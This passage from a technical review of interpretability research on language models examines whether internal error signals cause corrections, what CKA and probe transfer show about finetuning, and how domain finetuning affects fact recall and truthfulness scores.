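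The study concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, and presents activation patching as its strongest evidence. Mixing a state from a correct solution in equal parts with one from a new solution cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%. But two solutions to the same problem contain different text, so a state from one may not fit the other at all, which makes the drop weak evidence about the error signal. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, contrary to the claim that every intervention failed. All of that model's figures are close to multiples of one fifteenth, so the gain may be only two more correct answers out of 15.

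In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They took the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers and added it just before the first answer token, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

That result is less informative than it looks. The probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models the output probabilities detected errors better. The steering vector is also the same for every question, so it can't specify "acetaminophen" for one and "Hartford" for another. At best, it could help the model retrieve something it already encodes. Roy and colleagues also report only corrections, so it's unclear whether the steering changed the answers at all.

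*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a check in which steering towards a different answer should have changed the model's output, but it changed none of 400 answers. The study therefore drew no causal conclusion.

Steering can also fail because the probe has found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a linear regression probe's weight along each main axis of variation in the hidden states is

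$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_v$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ the variance along the axis, $n$ the number of cases and $\lambda$ the penalty on large weights. Suppose the model uses an axis with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and ignores one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused axis. With $\lambda/n = 1$, they are 0.2 and 0.001.

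In Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues trained such probes to recover people's birth years. Without a penalty, the probe's direction was 85 degrees from one they had optimised to change the model's prediction, and intervening along it had no effect. With a well-chosen penalty, the angle was 26 degrees and the intervention worked fairly well. The lack of a well-chosen penalty may explain some failures elsewhere, but probably not all. The maths probe did have a penalty, though nobody chose it based on its causal effect, and Roy and colleagues used a difference of averages instead of probe weights.

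*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split among the features that a single probe relied on. Changing those that the model also relied on altered both the probe's score and the model's behaviour, while changing the rest altered only the score. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, removing the planted wrong number cut the share of cases that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39% without a comparable gain in accuracy, so a weaker error signal doesn't guarantee a better answer.

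### A token that affects the verdict

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model uses an error signal. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, then read each question again with its own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to judge the answer "Y" or "N". Because the line break comes before the instruction, its hidden state can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict. A probe on this state at layer 30 of 62 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.99.

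For the causal tests, they measured how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the model accepts 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, $d'$ is about 1.6. If it accepts both equally often, $d'$ is 0.

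On 1,000 test questions, $d'$ was 1.17. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the answer's content and lowered $d'$ to 0.09. Restoring only the line break's original state after layer 30 raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the last answer token had its largest effect at layer 15, and restoring the last prompt token had its largest effect at layer 35. Restoring the token right after the line break had no effect, although a probe there could also predict the verdict.

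The line break isn't necessary, however. Replacing its state with an average changed $d'$ by at most 0.06 at any layer. Replacing the last answer token's state at layer 27 lowered $d'$ to 0.82, and replacing both states lowered it to 0.31, so the two positions seem to carry overlapping information. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, although replacing the answer tokens disrupted its verdicts less.

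These experiments restore the whole state at the line break, which may include a copy of the answer as well as a judgment about it. They show that later layers use information from the line break, but not that those layers use the particular direction found by the probe. It is plausible that the state includes a judgment, because the verdict probe predicts the verdict from that position, before the model has processed the instruction to give one.

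### What a cosine of 0.007 means

An error signal could simply reflect how easily the model retrieves the answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as a measure of retrievability. They trained a probe for this share at layer 30 and compared its weights $w_1$ with the weights $w_2$ of the verdict probe:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{|w_1|\,|w_2|} = 0.007$$

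This corresponds to an angle of 89.6 degrees, and they conclude that the two signals are geometrically independent.

A cosine of 0.007 is normal for unrelated directions in a large space. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 dimensions. If we take one direction as the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's 5,376 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/5,376 and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{5{,}376} = 0.014$. In two dimensions it would be 0.71. The small cosine therefore rules out nearly identical weights, but it doesn't show that the two directions are more separate than unrelated directions would be.

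A cosine near 0 between the two probes doesn't show that their scores are unrelated, because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. Suppose two of these numbers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If one probe uses only the first number and another uses only the second, the probes' cosine is 0 but their scores correlate at 0.9. The unpenalised birth-year probe was likewise almost perpendicular to a direction that controlled the same variable.

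Kumaran and colleagues also trained a verdict probe on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Its cosine similarity with the trivia probe was only 0.13, yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93. The trivia probe reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on the sentence task, so cosine similarity is a poor guide to how well a probe transfers.

A regression gives better evidence for two signals that are at least partly separate. Kumaran and colleagues used retrievability, stated confidence, the verdict and the answer's probability to predict whether the model would change its answer. Adding the verdict probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, so the state at the line break contains information that these measures miss. Twenty samples measure retrievability imprecisely, though, so some of the gain could still come from retrievability. A useful baseline for the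 cosine would be the cosine between two verdict probes trained on different halves of the questions. If that were also close to zero, we could infer little about retrievability from the value of 0.007.

### Why the causal results differ

The medical, maths and trivia steering studies and the verdict study all use versions of Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model alone can't explain their different results. The studies intervene at different points and define success differently.

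Roy and colleagues intervened before there was an answer to evaluate, while Kumaran and colleagues intervened after the answer was complete. Kumaran and colleagues also restored a state from the same text, which fits the surrounding computation better than an averaged direction or a state from another solution. In addition, a verdict requires only a choice between "Y" and "N", whereas a correction requires the right fact. An error signal can prompt a revision without supplying that fact. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the changed answers were right.

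Whether a second attempt helps also depends on the task. It raised Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 75.5% to 79.2%. In the maths study, it lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in both models, and retrying only the wrong solutions gained just 1 point. A model may recognise a wrong name and recall another, but in maths it has to repeat much of the reasoning that failed. This explanation is tentative because the prompts also differed.

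The studies disagree about whether error signals influence what a model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats them as a passive readout, while Kumaran and colleagues argue that they support both error detection and self-correction. None of the experiments settles this, because the maths study never asked the model for a verdict while manipulating its states, and the trivia study never changed the probe's direction on its own. The medical study's gain at high steering strength also conflicts with the claim that steering never helps, unless the gain would disappear under the controls the study lacked.

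## Whether finetuning reorganises the representations

A probe trained on a general model may stop working after finetuning, either because the finetuned model no longer encodes the error or because it encodes the error along another direction or in another layer. In the second case, finetuning has reorganised the representations, and a new probe trained on the finetuned model would still detect the error.

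Researchers disagree about where finetuning changes a model's representations. Some find changes mainly in the last layers, some find new directions in the middle layers, and some argue that knowledge moves from lower to higher layers. Much of the disagreement comes from their use of different measures, such as the similarity score CKA.

### What CKA compares

To compute CKA, researchers run the same texts through both models and collect the hidden states of one layer as the rows of two matrices, $H_b$ for the base model and $H_f$ for the finetuned one. They subtract the average row from each matrix and compute

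$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_b K_f)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_b^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_f^2)}}, \qquad K_b = H_b H_b^\top, \quad K_f = H_f H_f^\top$$

Each entry of $K_b$ or $K_f$ is the dot product of the centred states for two texts. If a model represents two questions about painkillers similarly and a question about contract law differently, the entry for the two painkiller questions will be higher than the entry for either of them with the contract law question. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it equals 1 if they match up to a constant factor.

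A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged and therefore leaves CKA at 1. Suppose an error probe for the base model simply reads the first of two numbers, and finetuning rotates all states by 90 degrees, from $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$:

| Case | Base state | Old probe's score | Finetuned state | Old probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Error | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
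| Correct | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| Correct | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

The rotation leaves every pair's dot product unchanged, including the two errors' dot product of 3. So CKA is exactly 1, but the old probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. A new probe that reads the second number separates the groups perfectly again.

CKA can also fall while the old probe keeps working. If finetuning leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by 4, CKA drops to 0.47 but the probe's scores stay the same.

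A small error signal can disappear with hardly any effect on CKA, because CKA depends mostly on the directions along which the states vary most. Suppose each state consists of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 regardless of errors, and the second is 1 for errors and −1 for correct cases. Setting the second number to 0 removes the error signal but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995.

### Testing the old probe on the new model

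Probe transfer tests whether the error direction still works after finetuning. Researchers train a probe on the base model's states and apply it, without retraining, to the finetuned model's states for the same texts, layer and token position. They also train a new probe on the finetuned model. If both probes score well, the old direction still works. If only the new probe does, the finetuned model encodes the error differently. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer recover the error from that layer. The errors should be planted so that their labels stay fixed.

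A partial rotation has a milder effect. If the scores are again normally distributed, with a gap of 1.4 standard deviations between errors and correct cases, the AUROC before rotation is 0.84. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating the error direction by an angle $\theta$ within the plane shrinks that gap to $1.4\cos\theta$. The old probe's AUROC falls to 0.76 at 45 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0.16 at 180 degrees, where the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

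It also helps to test the new probe on the base model. If finetuning rotates the old direction by 90 degrees, each probe fails on the other model. If finetuning adds a direction and keeps the old one, the old probe still works on the finetuned model, but a probe that relies on the added direction fails on the base model.

A probe can also fail to transfer because of how it was trained. The birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues showed that a probe trained without a suitable penalty can rely on directions that the model barely uses. Finetuning might alter those directions without affecting what the model does.

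Neither of the two CKA comparisons described below tests whether probes trained on the base model still work after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which certain behavioural directions stayed constant between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. This gives some indirect reason to expect that probes might still work, but it is weak evidence about an error direction after training on medicine or law.

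### The largest changes near the output

The view that finetuning mostly changes the upper layers goes back to work on BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) confirmed it in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, and found that finetuning moved clusters of examples with different labels apart but largely preserved their relative positions. They trained new probes for each version of the model, so they did not test whether probes transfer between versions. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that finetuning changed XLNet substantially but ELECTRA only slightly.

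In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the tuned versions had gone through SFT but no later training on human preferences. In the 32B model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. Cosine similarity between their states also fell most sharply near the end. A wholesale rotation of the middle layers is therefore unlikely, since a 90-degree rotation would reduce the cosine similarity to 0, but a small error signal could still have changed.

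Part of this pattern would arise even if finetuning changed every layer equally. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so differences accumulate with depth. If every layer contributes a difference of size 1 in an unrelated direction, the total difference has size 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. But this gradual growth would not explain a sharp drop after layer 56.

Changes in the weights show a similar trend. Zhao and colleagues finetuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how much the attention matrices changed. In the 13B model, the change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last layer. They left out the feed-forward matrices, which Meng and colleagues had linked to recalling facts.

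To test where training is most useful, they then divided the network into fifths and placed LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters about the same. On grade-school maths, training a single fifth of the 7B model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for LoRA on all layers. The paper calls this fifth "upper-middle", although its notation places it second from the input. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The layers that change most under ordinary finetuning are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train.

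Swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models gave results in the same direction, but the effects were tiny. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, replacing the first or last fifth of the 13B base model's layers with tuned ones reduced accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

### Four models and three tasks

Li and colleagues separated the size of a change from its importance more directly. They fully finetuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on two datasets for each of three tasks: sentiment classification, English-French translation and reading comprehension. They compared each model before and after training in several ways.

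One comparison measured how much attention changed between the base and finetuned models. At each position, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1. The divergence between each head's base and finetuned weights was computed with the formula used to fit the tuned lens, then averaged over positions, texts and the heads in each layer. This divergence has no upper limit. If a head gave half its attention to one token before finetuning and a millionth afterwards, that token alone would add about 6.6 to the divergence at that position, using natural logarithms. How the divergence varied across layers depended on the model and task, so no single depth stood out.

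Li and colleagues also applied the logit lens at every layer. They measured accuracy for sentiment, word overlap with the correct answer for reading comprehension, and similarity to the reference for translation. The later layers performed better than the early layers in both versions, and most of the improvement from finetuning appeared in the later layers. They interpret this improvement as the layers encoding more task information. But part of it may come from changes to the output head that make it better match states that already contained the information.

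CKA is computed without the output head. Across all models and tasks, it changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, where Li and colleagues report values of about 0.7 to 0.9. The rotation example contradicts their description of a CKA of 1 as an unchanged representation. Their results therefore show large changes in geometry near the output but don't establish that earlier layers kept their error or fact directions.

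To find out which parts mattered for the task, they used edge attribution patching. An edge connects the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The method compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one and estimates the importance of each edge as

$$S = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a}\mathcal{L}\cdot(a-a')\big]\big|$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the activations in the normal and corrupted runs. $\mathcal{L}$ is the score of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. The gradient $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ gives the change in $\mathcal{L}$ per unit of change in the activation. If it is 0.5 and the activation changes by 2, the estimated effect is 1. This approximation saves the researchers from patching every edge separately.

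A check that directly patched the 400 highest-ranked edges reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges clearly matter more, but the large effect of patching random ones shows that the rest of the network also contributes to performance.

Important edges were concentrated in fewer layers than attention changes were. Li and colleagues measured this with an entropy score that is 1 when a quantity is spread evenly over all layers and 0 when it is all in one layer. In a 16-layer model, an even spread over four layers would score 0.5. Importance scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 and were consistently lower than the scores for attention change. The layers whose attention changed the most were often not those with the most important edges, and Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak.

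This is plausible if the base model already has components that do much of the task. The finetuned model can then use those components mostly unchanged, while finetuning makes large changes elsewhere that hardly affect the answer.

Finetuning can still damage important components by changing them for another task. Finetuning on one task harmed performance on a dissimilar task more when the two shared a larger number of important edges. Li and colleagues froze the shared components and finetuned the rest, which improved performance on the other task in all nine combinations they report, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary finetuning. They did not compare this with freezing an equal number of random components, so some of the benefit may come from training less of the network.

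None of the three tasks requires the model to recall domain facts. In the reading task, the passage supplies the answer, and the corrupted prompt masks it. If the passage contains "a little white kitten" and the question is about its colour, the important edges carry "white" to the output. A medical model that has to recall the generic name of Tylenol may depend on other layers.

### New directions in the middle layers

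Training on a specialised field might also teach a model distinctions that its base version encodes poorly. For example, "discharge" can mean a patient leaving hospital or fluid leaking from a wound. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied this kind of problem by finetuning models with LoRA to identify a word's sense in context.

They asked whether LoRA reshapes directions that already separate the senses or creates new ones. Using causal tests and geometric comparisons, they found new directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the token positions that matter for the task. They call this "subspace extension" and use it to explain why the finetuned models do well on text like their training data but transfer poorly to other fields. When they concentrated LoRA's capacity in those layers, encouraged more varied directions and lightly calibrated the answer tokens,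 results improved both within and across fields. Because they made these changes together, it's unclear from the improvement how much the choice of layers contributed.

This result is consistent with a high CKA in the middle layers. A direction that separates two senses at one token may account for very little of the total variation, especially after averaging the states over all tokens in a text, as Zhao and colleagues did for CKA.

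Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found changes in both the middle and late layers. They used LoRA to finetune Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU questions, and compared finetuning with prompting that included up to five solved examples. They examined the last prompt token, just before the model chooses A, B, C or D.

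In Llama 3 8B, the geometry of the hidden states changed abruptly around layer 17 of 32, with or without finetuning. Just before that point, describing the hidden states locally took an estimated 14 independent coordinates for the base model, 16.5 for the base model with five examples, and 21 for the finetuned model. In the second half of the network, the finetuned model's hidden states formed clearer clusters by answer letter.

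Putting examples in the prompt and finetuning affected the model's early layers differently. With five examples in the prompt, states in the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped strongly by subject, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no relation between clusters and subjects and 1 means a perfect match. Without examples the score stayed below 0.27, and finetuning didn't produce the same clear grouping. A finetuned model can therefore answer about as well as a prompted one even though their internal states are quite different.

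MMLU includes medicine and law, so this experiment is closer to domain finetuning than experiments on sentiment or translation are. But the clusters by answer letter may largely reflect practice with the answer format, and they don't show that the model has stored new facts in its late layers.

### Whether knowledge moves upwards

In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) argue that finetuning moves task knowledge from lower to higher layers. They adapted the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues and compared Llama 2 7B with versions finetuned on maths, code and commonsense questions.

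Zhang and colleagues added noise to randomly chosen tokens, rather than to the subject of a single fact, and summed the recovered probability over every token of the correct output. They averaged these effects over many examples and divided each layer's effect by the total. The largest shares were in the lower layers of the base model and the higher layers of the finetuned model.

The higher layers can account for a larger share of the total effect after finetuning even if nothing has moved there from the lower layers. Suppose the lower half of the network has an effect of 6 and the upper half has an effect of 4, which gives shares of 60% and 40%. If finetuning raises the upper half's effect to 9, the lower half's share falls to 40% even though its effect is still 6. A maths solution also contains stock phrases and formatting as well as knowledge, and a finetuned model may depend on its higher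 layers to produce them.

A second experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the problem of shares. They used LoRA to finetune one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time on maths problems. Training a higher layer improved maths more and harmed performance on general questions less than training a lower one. The changes were about one or two percentage points. This is evidence that higher layers are a good place to train for maths, but it doesn't show that the lower layers' knowledge has moved.

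They then designed a version of LoRA that penalises changes more strongly in lower layers. Llama 7B scored 29.8% on MMLU before training. After training on commonsense questions, it scored 28.3% with this method and 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. They interpret the difference as better retention of knowledge. However, guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives about 25%, so the original model was only about five points above chance, and the 23.1% may mean that the model trained with ordinary LoRA had trouble with the answer format.

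### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The three accounts are easier to reconcile once the measurements are side by side:

| Quantity | Study | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention matrices | Zhao and colleagues | Last layers |
| Change in overall geometry (CKA) | Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Last layers |
| Gain in logit-lens performance | Li and colleagues | Later layers |
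| New directions for word senses | Wang and colleagues | Middle layers |
| Share of causal effect after finetuning | Zhang and colleagues | Higher layers |
| Benefit of training selected layers on maths | Zhao and colleagues | Mostly middle layers |
| Benefit of training one layer on maths | Zhang and colleagues | Higher layers |

These quantities can change independently. A weight change $\Delta W$ alters a component's output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, so even a large $\Delta W$ has no effect if $x$ is orthogonal to the directions it acts on. A change in the output can stretch the geometry without making errors easier to separate. A layer can also be essential to the answer even if finetuning doesn't change it.

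A medical model could therefore fit all three accounts. Its middle layers might learn to separate the senses of "discharge", its last layers might adapt their states to short exam answers, and the higher layers might then account for more of the causal effect. This is an inference from different models and tasks, and nobody appears to have measured all three changes in one domain-finetuned text model.

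The recommendations about which layers to train are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues got poor maths results from training only the last fifth of the network, while Zhang and colleagues got better results from training a single higher layer than a single lower one. The two groups used different models and trained different numbers of layers. "Higher" may also include some layers that Zhao and colleagues count as middle, so part of the conflict may come from how the groups label layers.

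They also disagree about forgetting. Zhao and colleagues regard the last layers as the main place where new training overwrites old knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues found that training lower layers did the most damage. The evidence against the last layers is weak. After LoRA training of OLMo 2 13B, perplexity on a set of instructions was 14.54 when only middle layers were trained, 14.65 for the last layers and 14.70 for all layers. These differences are only about 1%, and perplexity on instructions is a poor test of whether a model still knows facts such as which drug Tylenol contains.

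### Model size and LoRA

Li and colleagues found much larger attention changes in small models, with an average divergence of about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0 to 1 in Llama 2 7B. They suggest that larger models already have more reusable features and so need less change. But the models come from different Llama generations, and training for the 7B model generally used fewer passes over the data and smaller batches. The late drop in CKA appeared in models of every size, so size seems to affect the amount of change more than where in the network it occurs.

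With an inner dimension of 16, a LoRA correction to one matrix can add vectors in at most 16 independent directions, a limit that full finetuning doesn't have. In practice the correction may use far fewer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models finetuned on tasks that required applying what they had learned to situations outside the training data. It recorded the vectors that a LoRA correction on one component added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the correction mostly acted along a single line.

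Later layers can transform a simple correction in many ways, so it may not produce a simple change at the output. LoRA also doesn't confine change to the middle layers, since Doimo and colleagues found clearer answer clusters in the late layers of their LoRA-trained models. A fair comparison of the two methods would use each to finetune the same base model on the same data until both versions reached similar accuracy.

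### Traces of narrow training data

If every training example concerns the same topic, a model may learn to represent that topic even when its input is unrelated. Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly finetuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The finetuning data for these models included false facts about cake baking, bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

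Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each finetuned model and the model it was finetuned from, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted each average into a prompt designed to turn it into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the resulting words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. Across the groups of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

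One experiment tested whether the finetuned model used this difference by replacing its component along that direction with the base model's. The replacement made predictions on the finetuning data worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of the three, which suggests that the models had overfitted to their topic.

Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the trace. Mixing 4,000 ordinary texts with 40,000 training documents made a clear difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, this removed most of the trace, but the model also adopted the intended false facts less strongly. In vision-language models adapted to real specialist fields, the trace was weaker but still partly detectable. A medical text model trained on varied articles and general text would probably have a weaker trace than one trained only on bad medical advice.

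CKA would miss a shift of this kind if it were the same for every text, because the calculation subtracts the average state. Such a shift wouldn't affect the old probe's AUROC either. If finetuning adds a constant vector $\delta$ to every state, the probe's raw score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot\delta$$

Every score moves by the same amount, so the order of the scores stays the same. A fixed threshold can still end up in the wrong place, as it did for the smallest model on Villuri and colleagues' logic task.

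## What finetuning does to the readout of facts

Changes in hidden states matter to users only if they change what the model can answer. Finetuning can add a fact the model lacked, make a fact it already encoded easier to state, or block access to a fact it used to state. Finetuned models often fail to state or use facts that a different test can still bring out. The evidence below on medical finetuning and truthfulness comes only from outputs, while the evidence on unused facts and the wording of requests also comes from experiments on individual layers.

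### Telling a blocked fact from a missing one

A wrong answer looks the same whether the fact is blocked or missing, so researchers need a second test that doesn't rely on the model's free answers. This can be a probe or a multiple-choice question, and they have to run it before and after finetuning. For the fact that Tylenol contains acetaminophen, the results would ideally look like this:

| Effect of finetuning | Second test before | Free answer before | Second test after | Free answer after |
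|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the fact | Fails | Wrong | Succeeds | Right |
| Makes it easier to state | Succeeds | Wrong | Succeeds | Right |
| Blocks access to it | Succeeds | Right | Succeeds | Wrong |
| Erases it | Succeeds | Right | Fails | Wrong |

Real tests are less reliable than this. A probe can miss a fact that the model encodes in a complicated way, and a model can pick the right option by ruling out the others. The table is therefore more reliable for averages over many facts than for a single fact.

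It also helps to know whether the fact was in the model's training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of general models with a public training corpus, and wrote questions about things that the corpus mentions often or only once. For rare facts, a linear probe scored 84%, while the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. These percentages measure different things, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the models encode but can't state. The gap was smaller in larger models. Developers of a medical model could run the same comparison if they kept a record of its finetuning text.

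### Recall and recognition after medical finetuning

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen and colleagues used LoRA to train three models on the medical exam questions of MedMCQA. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly on MedMCQA and on MMLU, which both offer answer options. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, exact-match accuracy fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. The table also includes the group's remedy, a form of distillation, and gives all scores in percent:

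| Model | Training | MedMCQA | MMLU, non-medical | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 58.1 | 64.8 | 44.2 | 65.0 |
| | SFT | 59.4 | 65.5 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| | SFT and distillation | 60.1 | 65.2 | 42.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 56.2 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 33.0 |
| | SFT | 61.3 | 73.8 | 49.0 | 23.3 |
| | SFT and distillation | 62.0 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 51.5 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 30.6 |
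| | SFT | 55.8 | 67.5 | 45.9 | 1.0 |
| | SFT and distillation | 55.4 | 68.1 | 54.9 | 9.0 |

Chen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks cover different facts, so finetuning might have damaged knowledge of trivia but not of exam material. They therefore tested the same TriviaQA facts in both formats. Exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer also ranked first about as often as before.

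This result suggests that many failures arise after the answer has begun. If the right first token is still the model's top choice, greedy decoding starts correctly, so any error must come later. In a sample of 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly, 77.3% of the finetuned model's answers had the wrong format or were too long. Exact-match scoring marks "Hartford, Connecticut" wrong if the answer key lists only "Hartford". With four solved examples in the prompt, the finetuned model answered 90.0% of these questions correctly.

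If those 300 cases are typical, formatting explains roughly three quarters of the 21-point drop. The remaining 5 points or so include wrong names, refusals and valid answers that the key doesn't list. Chen and colleagues call the whole pattern "factual access failure", but that term covers both answers where the model retrieved the fact and formatted it wrong, such as "Hartford, Connecticut", and answers where it didn't retrieve the fact, such as "Boston".

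Exact match can exaggerate how much a model loses in finetuning. Qwen2.5 3B's exact match score fell to 1.0%, but its F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, was still 13.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If a model answers "Hartford, Connecticut" and the correct answer is "Hartford", these shares are 0.5 and 1, so F1 is 0.67 while exact match is 0. But Qwen2.5 3B's F1 was 39.1% before finetuning, so extra words don't explain the whole loss.

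Recognition also declined in some cases. Both Qwen models lost 13 to 16 points on TruthfulQA, which Chen and colleagues scored by the share of probability on true options rather than by free answers. A problem with answer format therefore can't easily explain the drop. Finetuning apparently led these models to assign a larger share of probability to common misconceptions.

Their remedy, Recall-Anchored Distillation, tries to keep the model's general writing behaviour close to the original while it learns medicine. Alongside the medical questions, the model reads 10,000 passages in the style of Wikipedia. At each token $t$ of a passage's continuation, training compares the next-token probabilities of the finetuned model, $p_t$, with those of the original, $q_t$:

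$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t),\ \tau\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of continuation tokens, $\alpha = 1.5$ sets the weight of the second term, and $\tau = 5$ keeps a few tokens from dominating that term. Switching off the LoRA correction restores the original model, so there is no need to keep a separate copy.

Ordinary training and distillation use the same passages differently. Suppose a passage continues with "physician", and the original model gives "physician" a probability of 0.40 and "doctor" 0.35. Ordinary training pushes the probability of "physician" towards 1, while distillation trains the model to match both original probabilities. In Llama, ordinary training on the passages lowered TriviaQA accuracy further, to 32.9%, while distillation raised it to 51.6%, so extra general text alone doesn't protect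 recall.

Distillation recovered only part of the loss, and the amount varied by model and benchmark. On TriviaQA, it recovered 36% of the loss in Llama, 27% in Qwen2.5 3B and only 4% in Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, it recovered more than half of the loss in the Qwen models.

### Truthfulness after training on medicine, law and finance

The cost in truthfulness also depends on the model and the field. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, finetuned three small assistants with LoRA on healthcare, law or finance. The healthcare data combined medical licensing questions with questions about research abstracts, the legal data came from court cases and contracts, and the finance data mixed general financial questions with sentences to classify by sentiment. The table gives the share of probability on true answers in TruthfulQA, averaged over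 three training runs:

| Model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Gemma lost about 13% of its score after healthcare training and 11% after finance training, but almost nothing after legal training. Llama lost a little after healthcare training and gained about 0.02 in the other two fields. That gain is small given that scores from repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 0.013, and Paramkusham ran no significance tests. Adding misleading statements to the training data changed the averages by at most 0.01.

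Gemma and the two Qwen models in the MedMCQA experiment started with high TruthfulQA scores, so their scores could fall the furthest. General assistant training may have taught these models to avoid common misconceptions, and domain finetuning may have partly undone this. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, lost only 1.5 points. But Llama 3.2 1B had that training and still gained in two fields, so this can't be the whole explanation.

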